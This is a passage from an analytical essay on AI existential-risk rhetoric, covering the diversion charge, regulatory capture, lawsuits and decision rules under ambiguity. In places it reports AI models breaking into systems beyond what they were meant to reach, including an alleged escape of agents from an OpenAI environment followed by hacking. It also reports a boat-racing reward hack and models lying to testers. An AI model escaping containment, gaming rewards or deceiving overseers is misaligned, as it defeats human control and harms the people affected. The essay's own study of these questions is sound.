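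The incidents also do little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor. If developers published how many tests they had run, and in how many a model had noticed the mistake and stopped, the incidents could help forecasters estimate how often models will break into systems they should leave alone. Turning that rate into a probability of extinction would still require guessing at every later step, including whether people would notice and whether they could shut the system down. A campaigner who calls the break-ins proof that AI will escape human control is therefore understating the uncertainty. A company that treated them as just a configuration error would be leaving out the part its own engineers could not blame on the configuration.

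Outsiders know most of these details because the companies chose to release them, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Microsoft chose not to release such details about Bing Chat in 2023. Other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Requiring developers to report these incidents would help regulators learn about them without stopping anyone from building or releasing a model.

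## The charge that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from documented harms

Other critics object to the debate about catastrophe itself, however good the evidence on each side. They argue that the time legislators spend on human extinction leaves them less time for hiring software that discriminates, and that AI companies benefit from this. If they are right, a company can avoid regulation without disputing any studies, because a regulator who believes the software discriminates may still never get round to dealing with it.

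### The pause letter and AlgorithmWatch's accusation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, and "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" (reprinted in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). In support they cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

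The four researchers did not welcome the citation. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with visions of the future. They wrote that the harms of AI were already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They also said regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege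 that some of us don't have."

A sincere warning can also use up attention, so this criticism does not depend on anyone's bad faith. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a stronger accusation. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. The cigarette executives who met at the Plaza in 1953 asked for more evidence of harm, and he accepts that technology companies still do this over social media. With AI, he argues, they have reversed the method and publicise vast future dangers instead of doubting present ones. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law that threatened the companies' profits by addressing problems such as discrimination. In his account, talk of extinction made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only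 ones who could control the technology. He doubts that anybody planned this at a secret meeting, and thinks executives probably noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

The reversal is at best partial, because AI companies still dispute present harms. OpenAI, for example, denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. Kayser-Bril's argument also requires that companies promoted the story of catastrophe, that the public or officials paid less attention to documented harms as a result, and that this drop in attention left people with weaker protection.

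### Who spread the warnings

On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, joined more than 350 other people in signing a one-sentence statement about AI (Goudarzi, 2023). According to the statement, reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bender replied by comparing the signatories to people who shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from what they are doing.

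The pause letter is weaker evidence. Kayser-Bril attributes it to executives including Elon Musk, and notes that none of them paused. Musk had set up a new AI company the month the letter came out, and his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. But Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose work the pause would have interrupted, did not sign. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories about their reasons. Some hoped to push slow-moving regulators to act, and others wanted to correct the public's picture of AI, which they thought swung between existential threat and miracle cure.

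Such warnings are also much older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Nick Bostrom published his book on superintelligence in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent people giving the warning now, made their careers largely in universities. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely.

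Insiders and outsiders are hard to separate, though. Musk and others founded OpenAI partly because they feared what somebody else might build, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic for similar reasons. The companies adopted existing warnings of catastrophe rather than inventing them. That makes it more likely that their leaders believe the warnings, but they can profit from them even if they do.

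Some executives have made the diversion argument themselves. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction. A company can use this argument to avoid rules on advanced models just as easily as another can use warnings of extinction to avoid rules on discrimination.

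*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also challenges the charge, noting that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. These agreements would have silenced warnings of catastrophe along with every other complaint, so a company that wanted the public to think about extinction would have had little reason to ask for them. The paper does allow that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract people from present harms.

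### Whether attention moved

Officials began to talk about extinction. According to Kayser-Bril, US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar* records discussions of the subject in the White House and Downing Street as well.

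The diversion argument holds only if attention to catastrophe reduces attention to documented harms. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, four AI researchers gave a reason to expect this: people and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from each other about where to direct it. But the attention given to catastrophe could come from subjects unrelated to AI. Someone who first reads about AI because of extinction risk may also go on to read about biased software.

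Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

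Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the difference the existential headlines made to these ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

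| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
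| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. In February, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what the diversion charge predicts. In June, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

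The May result for impact is the exception. People who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact, by almost half a point out of ten, and the difference only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June each participant also rated every statement in a category instead of one chosen at random, which should give a steadier measure. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But a small effect could still exist, and Hoes and Gilardi tested no Britons in June.

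The design also leaves out much of what the critics fear. Participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, whereas the public has heard about extinction for years. They rated each danger separately, so they never had to choose between them, as a committee with limited time must. Neither the control group nor the group that read about extinction saw headlines about immediate harms, so comparing the two cannot show what readers lose when a newspaper prints a story about extinction *instead of* one about biased software. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does. In a statement from the University of Zurich, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

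For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find and classify the harms described in them. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, a category that includes lost jobs, came up most often. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. Talk of extinction had therefore not driven other dangers out of the news, although a total for almost three years could hide a temporary drop in coverage of those dangers after May 2023. The team also could not collect articles behind paywalls, which may be the ones that officials read.

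Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings about extinction showed the least in every demographic group. Kayser-Bril suggests that politicians and journalists found extinction more relatable than statistical bias. The public apparently didn't, though politicians may respond differently.

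*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects official agendas, funding and expertise. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp describe how such effects might arise. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to reasoning in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any injury to people alive now. An official who reasoned this way would put catastrophe first no matter how much evidence of present harm she saw.

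Müller and Spielkamp also cite funding, including $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That sum does not show where the money would otherwise have gone, and funders of work on documented harms did not withdraw when talk of extinction spread. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to change course, so these grants are better evidence against a sudden loss of funding than against a slow one.

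Governments' agendas in autumn 2023 offer evidence both for and against the charge. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe. The British government said that existing national and international processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation. But in the same week President Biden issued an executive order that covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had warned in October that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

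### Whether Europe weakened its protections

The AI Act is a good test of the claim about weaker protection, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before extinction became a political subject, and legislators adopted it in June 2024, after it had. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, eight bans took effect in February 2025, on practices such as social scoring and software that reads employees' emotions. The Act also created duties for "high-risk" uses, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who can have a loan. Most of these rules concern documented harms. The Act still contained such protections after a year of talk about extinction, though nobody can know whether it would have been stricter without that talk.

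Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the Act "a few months" after repeating the extinction statement, but the dates do not support this. She repeated the statement in a September 2023 speech in which she also urged legislators to adopt the Act as soon as possible. On 19 November 2025, more than two years later, the Commission proposed delaying parts of it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

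The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and did weaken protection for a time. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems built into products such as lifts and toys, they will start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment also relaxed a rule that companies must ensure their staff understand AI. Until the high-risk duties start, a job applicant rejected by biased software must rely on older laws, which the Commission considers insufficient for AI.

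Officials gave paperwork and cost as the reasons for the delay. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission had originally wanted the duties to start only once standards or other guidance were available, with fixed final deadlines. The Council's announcement of the final vote, reprinted in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, stressed competitiveness, traced the law to two reports on Europe's economy, and did not mention catastrophe.

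Officials do not always give their real reasons, and companies had lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms asked for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. But they seem to have been stressing the cost of regulation, an older tactic that opponents of climate policy also used and that does not require any mention of extinction. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found Europe's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act as overregulation and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

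The amendment does fit the diversion argument in one respect, because it left the rules on general-purpose models unchanged, as HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* notes. These rules include the parts of the Act most concerned with catastrophe, so developers of the most powerful models already have duties, while sellers of hiring software can put theirs off until 2027. A simpler explanation, however, is that legislators would have had to suspend general-purpose rules that had applied since August 2025, whereas the high-risk duties had not yet begun.

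The same amendment also added protection against documented harms. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators cut the extra time companies had to start marking AI-generated content from six months to three. Several pages of the preamble cover the new ban, including even what counts as a realistic image, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction had taken up the legislators' attention.

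The order of events also fits the diversion argument poorly. European legislators agreed on their protections soon after the warnings of 2023, and postponed some of them after officials had shifted their attention to economic growth. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, presenting it as an obstacle to innovation. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

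A subtler diversion might have happened inside the agencies that enforce the rules. For example, if the Commission had moved its few technical experts from hiring software to general-purpose models, it could have taken longer to address documented harms without anyone having decided to delay that work. Researchers would need to check staffing records and budgets, since opinion surveys and the text of a law wouldn't reveal such a shift.

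## The charge that alarm is raised to win rules, money or attention

People who say that talk of catastrophe diverts attention usually want more regulation, at least of present harms. Opponents of regulation say instead that AI companies use such talk to frighten the public into supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. A related accusation is that fear attracts customers and investors by making the companies' products look powerful.

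### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described how companies can gain from rules imposed on them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). After joining a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations in 1976, he was surprised to find that some companies feared he would get rid of rules that were costly to their industry. He explained this by analogy with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, but bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also gained because the laws shut their legal competitors for the day.

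Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They liked a ban on Sunday sales because it removed competitors, but would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, since they would have lost customers. He therefore suggested looking for rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms, or that require a particular technology. For example, a 1977 US law made every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states celebrated the law, as did most environmental groups.

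Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied this model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers tend to win even when the Baptists are right about the danger. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with "too big to fail" banks, and points out that those banks are now much larger.

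A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, which is the kind of rule Andreessen had in mind. But *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that after Andreessen said on a podcast that "big companies" wanted a cartel, his firm's spokesperson declined to say which ones.

Andreessen also applies Yandle's model too broadly. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and *The Precautionary Empire*, from his firm a16z, later made a similar accusation against advocacy groups. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself, whereas a university pays a researcher who studies AI risk whether or not a legislature acts. If being paid for a view were enough to discredit it, Andreessen's would be suspect too, since his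 firm invests in AI start-ups and has helped fund a super PAC that supports light regulation.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known accusation against a particular company came two years later. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic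 Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

A suspicious reader can find support for this charge in Clark's speech, where he said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that there would surely be some crisis. But he mostly asked for disclosure, urging people who worried about jobs, mental health or misbehaving AI to force companies like his to publish their data on these subjects.

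Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the attack, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company preferred a single federal standard but had supported a California law, SB 53, because Congress was too slow. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. Anthropic had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

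SB 53 burdens the established companies and spares the newcomers, so by Yandle's test it does not look like a bootlegger's law. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence on the states. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and few of those bills were about the most advanced models.

Other details fit his accusation better. Anthropic had been publishing a safety protocol since 2023, so SB 53 made its large rivals do what it was already doing, much as a firm with scrubbers might like a law that requires them. But publishing a document takes Google or Meta little effort, so the requirement would do little to hold them back. In his statement, Amodei also argues for keeping American chips out of Chinese data centres, which would do more to slow Anthropic's foreign competitors. He gives national security as the reason and says that Anthropic loses revenue by refusing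 to sell to companies under Chinese control. He could have both motives, and Yandle's theory does not require the public argument to be false.

OpenAI's record suggests a different kind of self-interest. A month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose systems. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, saying that such rules should be federal. One might expect a company that wanted strict regulation as a barrier against rivals to welcome at least one of these laws. Supporting regulation in general while opposing particular laws can earn a company a reputation for responsibility without restricting it much. OpenAI may also simply have thought these laws were bad.

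### Whether danger sells the product

An AI company could also profit from alarm without new rules. Warning that its software may one day escape human control implies that the software is extraordinarily powerful, and an investor who half believes this may pay more for a share. Andreessen makes a similar point by quoting a remark he attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer's regret over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He applies it to AI scientists who express fear of their own work.

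OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text generator, is probably the best example. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version because people might misuse it, and newspapers called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The warning drew much attention to a laboratory that few people outside the field had heard of, but the attention did not lead to sales of the model because OpenAI gave it away.

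Sales are harder to explain this way. In his statement, Amodei said that Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, during which its leaders repeatedly warned about AI. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, which could test whether the software worked, and a bank that wants a coding assistant has no obvious reason to prefer one that might go rogue. Investors are more likely to respond to talk of enormous future power, but they also see the sales figures. It would take something like an experiment to find out whether they would value the same company less if its executives had kept quiet.

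### Lawsuits that quote the warnings

Raising alarm has also caused problems for AI companies. By December 2025 Anthropic's relations with the White House were so strained that Amodei went to Washington to repair them, Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. The warnings also came up in court when four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco judge on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

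The groups sued under California's unfair competition law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. The suit also relies on statements by the companies' leaders. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

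The complaint also quotes Altman, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). In 2015 he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark reads like a dark joke. He made it months before he co-founded OpenAI, so he was not promoting that company's products.

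In the tobacco case, government lawyers used private memos to show that the companies had lied in public. The groups suing the AI companies are using public warnings to show that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. If these groups win, lawyers will probably advise executives to say less about what they fear, which would leave the public with less information about the risk.

Other plaintiffs want courts to slow the companies down. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight states asked for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure they shared human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI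 Development* (2026).

AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They accuse the companies of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down together. The alleged agreement is close to the cartel that Andreessen predicted, although he expected governments to create it. It is also what many people who fear catastrophe had been asking for. A joint slowdown might both reduce the danger and protect the leading companies from competition with one another.

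Some of the people Andreessen would call Baptists have also turned against Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The group had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. The new statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

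Anthropic has long argued that if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, a developer that cares about safety should be among the leaders. Its executives may well believe this, but the argument also justifies doing what is most profitable. The statement did not visibly deter investors. The shares rose 17% on their first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. This does not prove that investors were paying for the alarm, since they were also buying a fast-growing business.

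These lawsuits and statements make it less plausible that alarm is a cheap and reliable way to make money. They are weaker evidence about what the executives intended, because someone who hoped to profit from a warning in 2023 might not have foreseen how plaintiffs would use it in 2026.

### Putting a number on extinction

Whatever their motives, people who urge caution can misrepresent how much anyone knows. Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly" puts an exact probability on a vague event. The phrase could mean human extinction, a worldwide dictatorship or something less drastic, so two people could cite the same figure and be worried about very different things.

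A more widely quoted figure came from a poll of more than 700 AI researchers. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, wrote in the *New York Times* that half of those polled had put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent at 10% or more. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10% chance it would crash.

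The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2022 with 738 participants. The 10% is the median answer from only 162 of them, who were asked about human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human power, caused by people's inability to control AI. Another 149 answered a broader question about AI causing the same outcomes for any reason. Their median was 5%, even though the broader event cannot be less likely than the narrower one it includes. A survey of 2,778 researchers the following year produced the same two medians, so chance differences between small groups probably don't explain the gap. The wording of the question apparently changed the answer by a factor of two. The aeroplane comparison is also weak, because aircraft engineers can count past crashes.

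Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can justify numerical estimates of existential risk from AI well enough to base policy on them. The best defence of the numbers is that words are even less precise. One reader may take "a serious risk" to mean one in a thousand and another may take it to mean one in three, without either noticing that they disagree. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which here would mean anything from about 3% to 30%. Ord's figure does not understate the uncertainty as long as people repeat this warning with it, but campaigners and headline writers often leave the warning out.

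### Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it.

Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they do not fully understand the result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to end up with aims that only loosely resemble what its makers wanted. If it became much more capable than people, they argue, it would pursue those aims at people's expense, and people could not stop it. Engineers usually learn from failures and try again, but in this case nobody would survive to do so.

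Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence by pointing out that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. A beginner who plays chess against the best computer program cannot foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. They claim to know that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, but not when one will arrive or how it would kill people.

The chess comparison assumes that a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent, which many experts dispute. A chess program plays to win because its programmers gave it that goal. Someone could accept that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity and still think developers have a fair chance of avoiding one. Better training might give it aims compatible with human survival, or tests on weaker models might reveal the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares have replied to both suggestions, but other researchers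 who know their replies still give far lower probabilities. Presenting the book's conclusion as settled therefore deflates ambiguity. That does not make it insincere. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued for similar conclusions for years, and they set out their reasons so that readers can check them.

### When not knowing becomes a reason for caution

Other advocates of caution stress how little anyone knows. The 2023 letter calling for a pause said that not even the creators of advanced AI could understand, predict or reliably control it. Clark similarly said he could not rule out that a future AI would want to influence the design of its successor.

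The main defence of this argument is that delaying a safe technology postpones its benefits by some years, while building a lethal one is a mistake nobody can correct. But hardly anything can be ruled out completely, including the possibility that a delay would lead to millions of deaths by holding back new medicines. The argument therefore needs reasons to take the danger seriously beyond the fact that nobody has disproved it. Clark does offer some, such as the tendency of AI systems to behave strangely when their goals are slightly wrong.

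Campaigners sometimes give an alarming number in one speech and stress ignorance in the next. The two statements can be consistent if they answer different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares can be nearly certain what superintelligence would do and have no idea when anyone will build it. Amodei's one-in-four estimate does not conflict with Clark's uncertainty about what goals a future AI might have.

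When both statements are about the same probability, the speaker has to present the number as a rough summary of a range, and the policy has to make sense across that range or come with a stated reason for favouring one end. Suppose the credible range for catastrophe runs from 1% to 25%. A rule requiring safety tests would reduce the chance by a tenth of its original value, and its drawbacks are as bad as a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. The rule is then worth having if the original chance is above 0.1%, because a tenth of 0.1% is 0.01%. The whole range is above 0.1%, so a supporter can defend the rule whether she quotes 25% or admits that she does not know the probability.

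A ban is harder to defend. Suppose it would halve the chance of catastrophe but, by delaying cures and much else, do as much harm as a 5% chance of catastrophe. It would be worthwhile only if the original chance were above 10%. If a campaigner supports the ban by quoting a 25% chance, then answers a critic of that figure by saying that nobody knows and so people should be careful, she has changed her argument without saying so. She could instead adopt the worst-case rule, which judges each option by its least favourable credible probability. But she would have to apply it to the ban too, including the chance that it would push development into secret laboratories.

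She also has to let the evidence move her range in both directions. If she treats a frightening test result as information but a reassuring one as proof of how little anyone knows, her range can only move up. A campaign is harder to accuse of inconsistency, because some of its members may be nearly certain of disaster and others merely unsure, and neither group is responsible for what the other says. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a report that criticizes what it calls fear appeals and threat inflation, grants that many critics of AI have argued in a level-headed way.

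### Whether a prediction of doom can be tested

Andreessen accepts that questioning people's motives is not enough, and he also calls the belief that AI might kill everyone unscientific. He asks what testable hypothesis it contains and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He says the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

Critics can fairly object that some versions of the argument for AI risk are unfalsifiable. A believer may treat a model's lies to its testers as evidence of danger, but also say that a model that behaves perfectly is clever enough to hide its intentions until it can win. The suspicion is reasonable, because a capable system might do this, but someone who interprets every result this way has a belief that no test can weaken. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they argue that good behaviour in weaker systems is little evidence of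 how a system strong enough to escape control would behave.

The best reply is that scientists can test parts of an argument even when they cannot test the whole. They cannot test whether smoke from a full nuclear war would chill the planet, but they can measure how high smoke from large wildfires rises and how long it stays there. Researchers can also examine parts of the argument about AI now, such as the prediction that training will sometimes give systems goals their makers did not intend. Clark recalls an early example from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI. A program trained to play a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles and repeatedly set itself on fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

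That case shows only that the problem exists in a game. Researchers can also measure whether models pursue unintended goals more or less often as they become more capable, whether they resist shutdown, and whether tools that examine a model's internal workings can detect deception. If unintended goals became rarer with each generation, and the tools caught nearly every deception that researchers planted, the argument for doom would be weaker. People who fear catastrophe would answer Andreessen most convincingly by saying in advance which results would lower their estimates of the risk, and by how much.

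None of these tests can fully settle whether a system much more capable than people would behave like the weaker ones. Andreessen's confidence depends on the same untested inference from weaker systems to stronger ones. He wrote that people control AI, and that it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The break-ins of 2026 count against his claim about control, because models entered real companies' systems when their developers had not intended it. He also claimed that no AI will ever decide to kill people, which is as hard to test in advance as the prediction that one will.

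## Whether ambiguity pushes policy toward caution or delay

Cigarette companies spent decades telling the public that nobody knew whether smoking caused cancer, and they would probably not have paid for this if they had expected it to put smokers off. Yet if people dislike unknown odds, the doubt should have frightened them. A product that may or may not cause cancer resembles Ellsberg's urn with the unknown mix, which most people would rather not bet on.

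Part of the explanation is that a wide range of probabilities can count for or against a product, depending on how the decision-maker uses the range and on what happens if she does nothing. Doubt often lowers people's estimate of a danger as well as making them less sure of it. People who want to keep a product also have a reason to interpret doubt in its favour.

### Two decision rules

Economists have proposed several rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2017) compares two that can lead people who agree on all the facts to opposite choices.

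Suppose a harm will happen with probability *p*, and the evidence supports any value of *p* within some range. Let *L*(*a*, *p*) be the expected loss from option *a* if *p* is the true probability.

- Under the worst-case rule, the decision-maker finds the highest value of *C*(*a*, *p*) in the range for each option, and picks the option for which this highest value is lowest. Economists call this maxmin expected utility, because they usually write it in terms of benefits instead of costs.
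- Under the unanimity rule, she starts from a default *d* and leaves it for *a* only if *C*(*a*, *p*) is lower than *C*(*d*, *p*) at every *p* in the range. If each option is better at some probabilities, she stays with the default.

When the range shrinks to a single number, both rules come down to picking the option with the lower expected cost.

Suppose an unregulated product has a probability *p* of causing harm that costs 100. Regulation would cost 5 whether or not the harm happened, and would reduce the cost of the harm to 20. The expected cost is then 100*p* without regulation and 5 + 20*p* with it. Regulation is cheaper if 80*p* is more than 5, or if *p* is above 0.0625.

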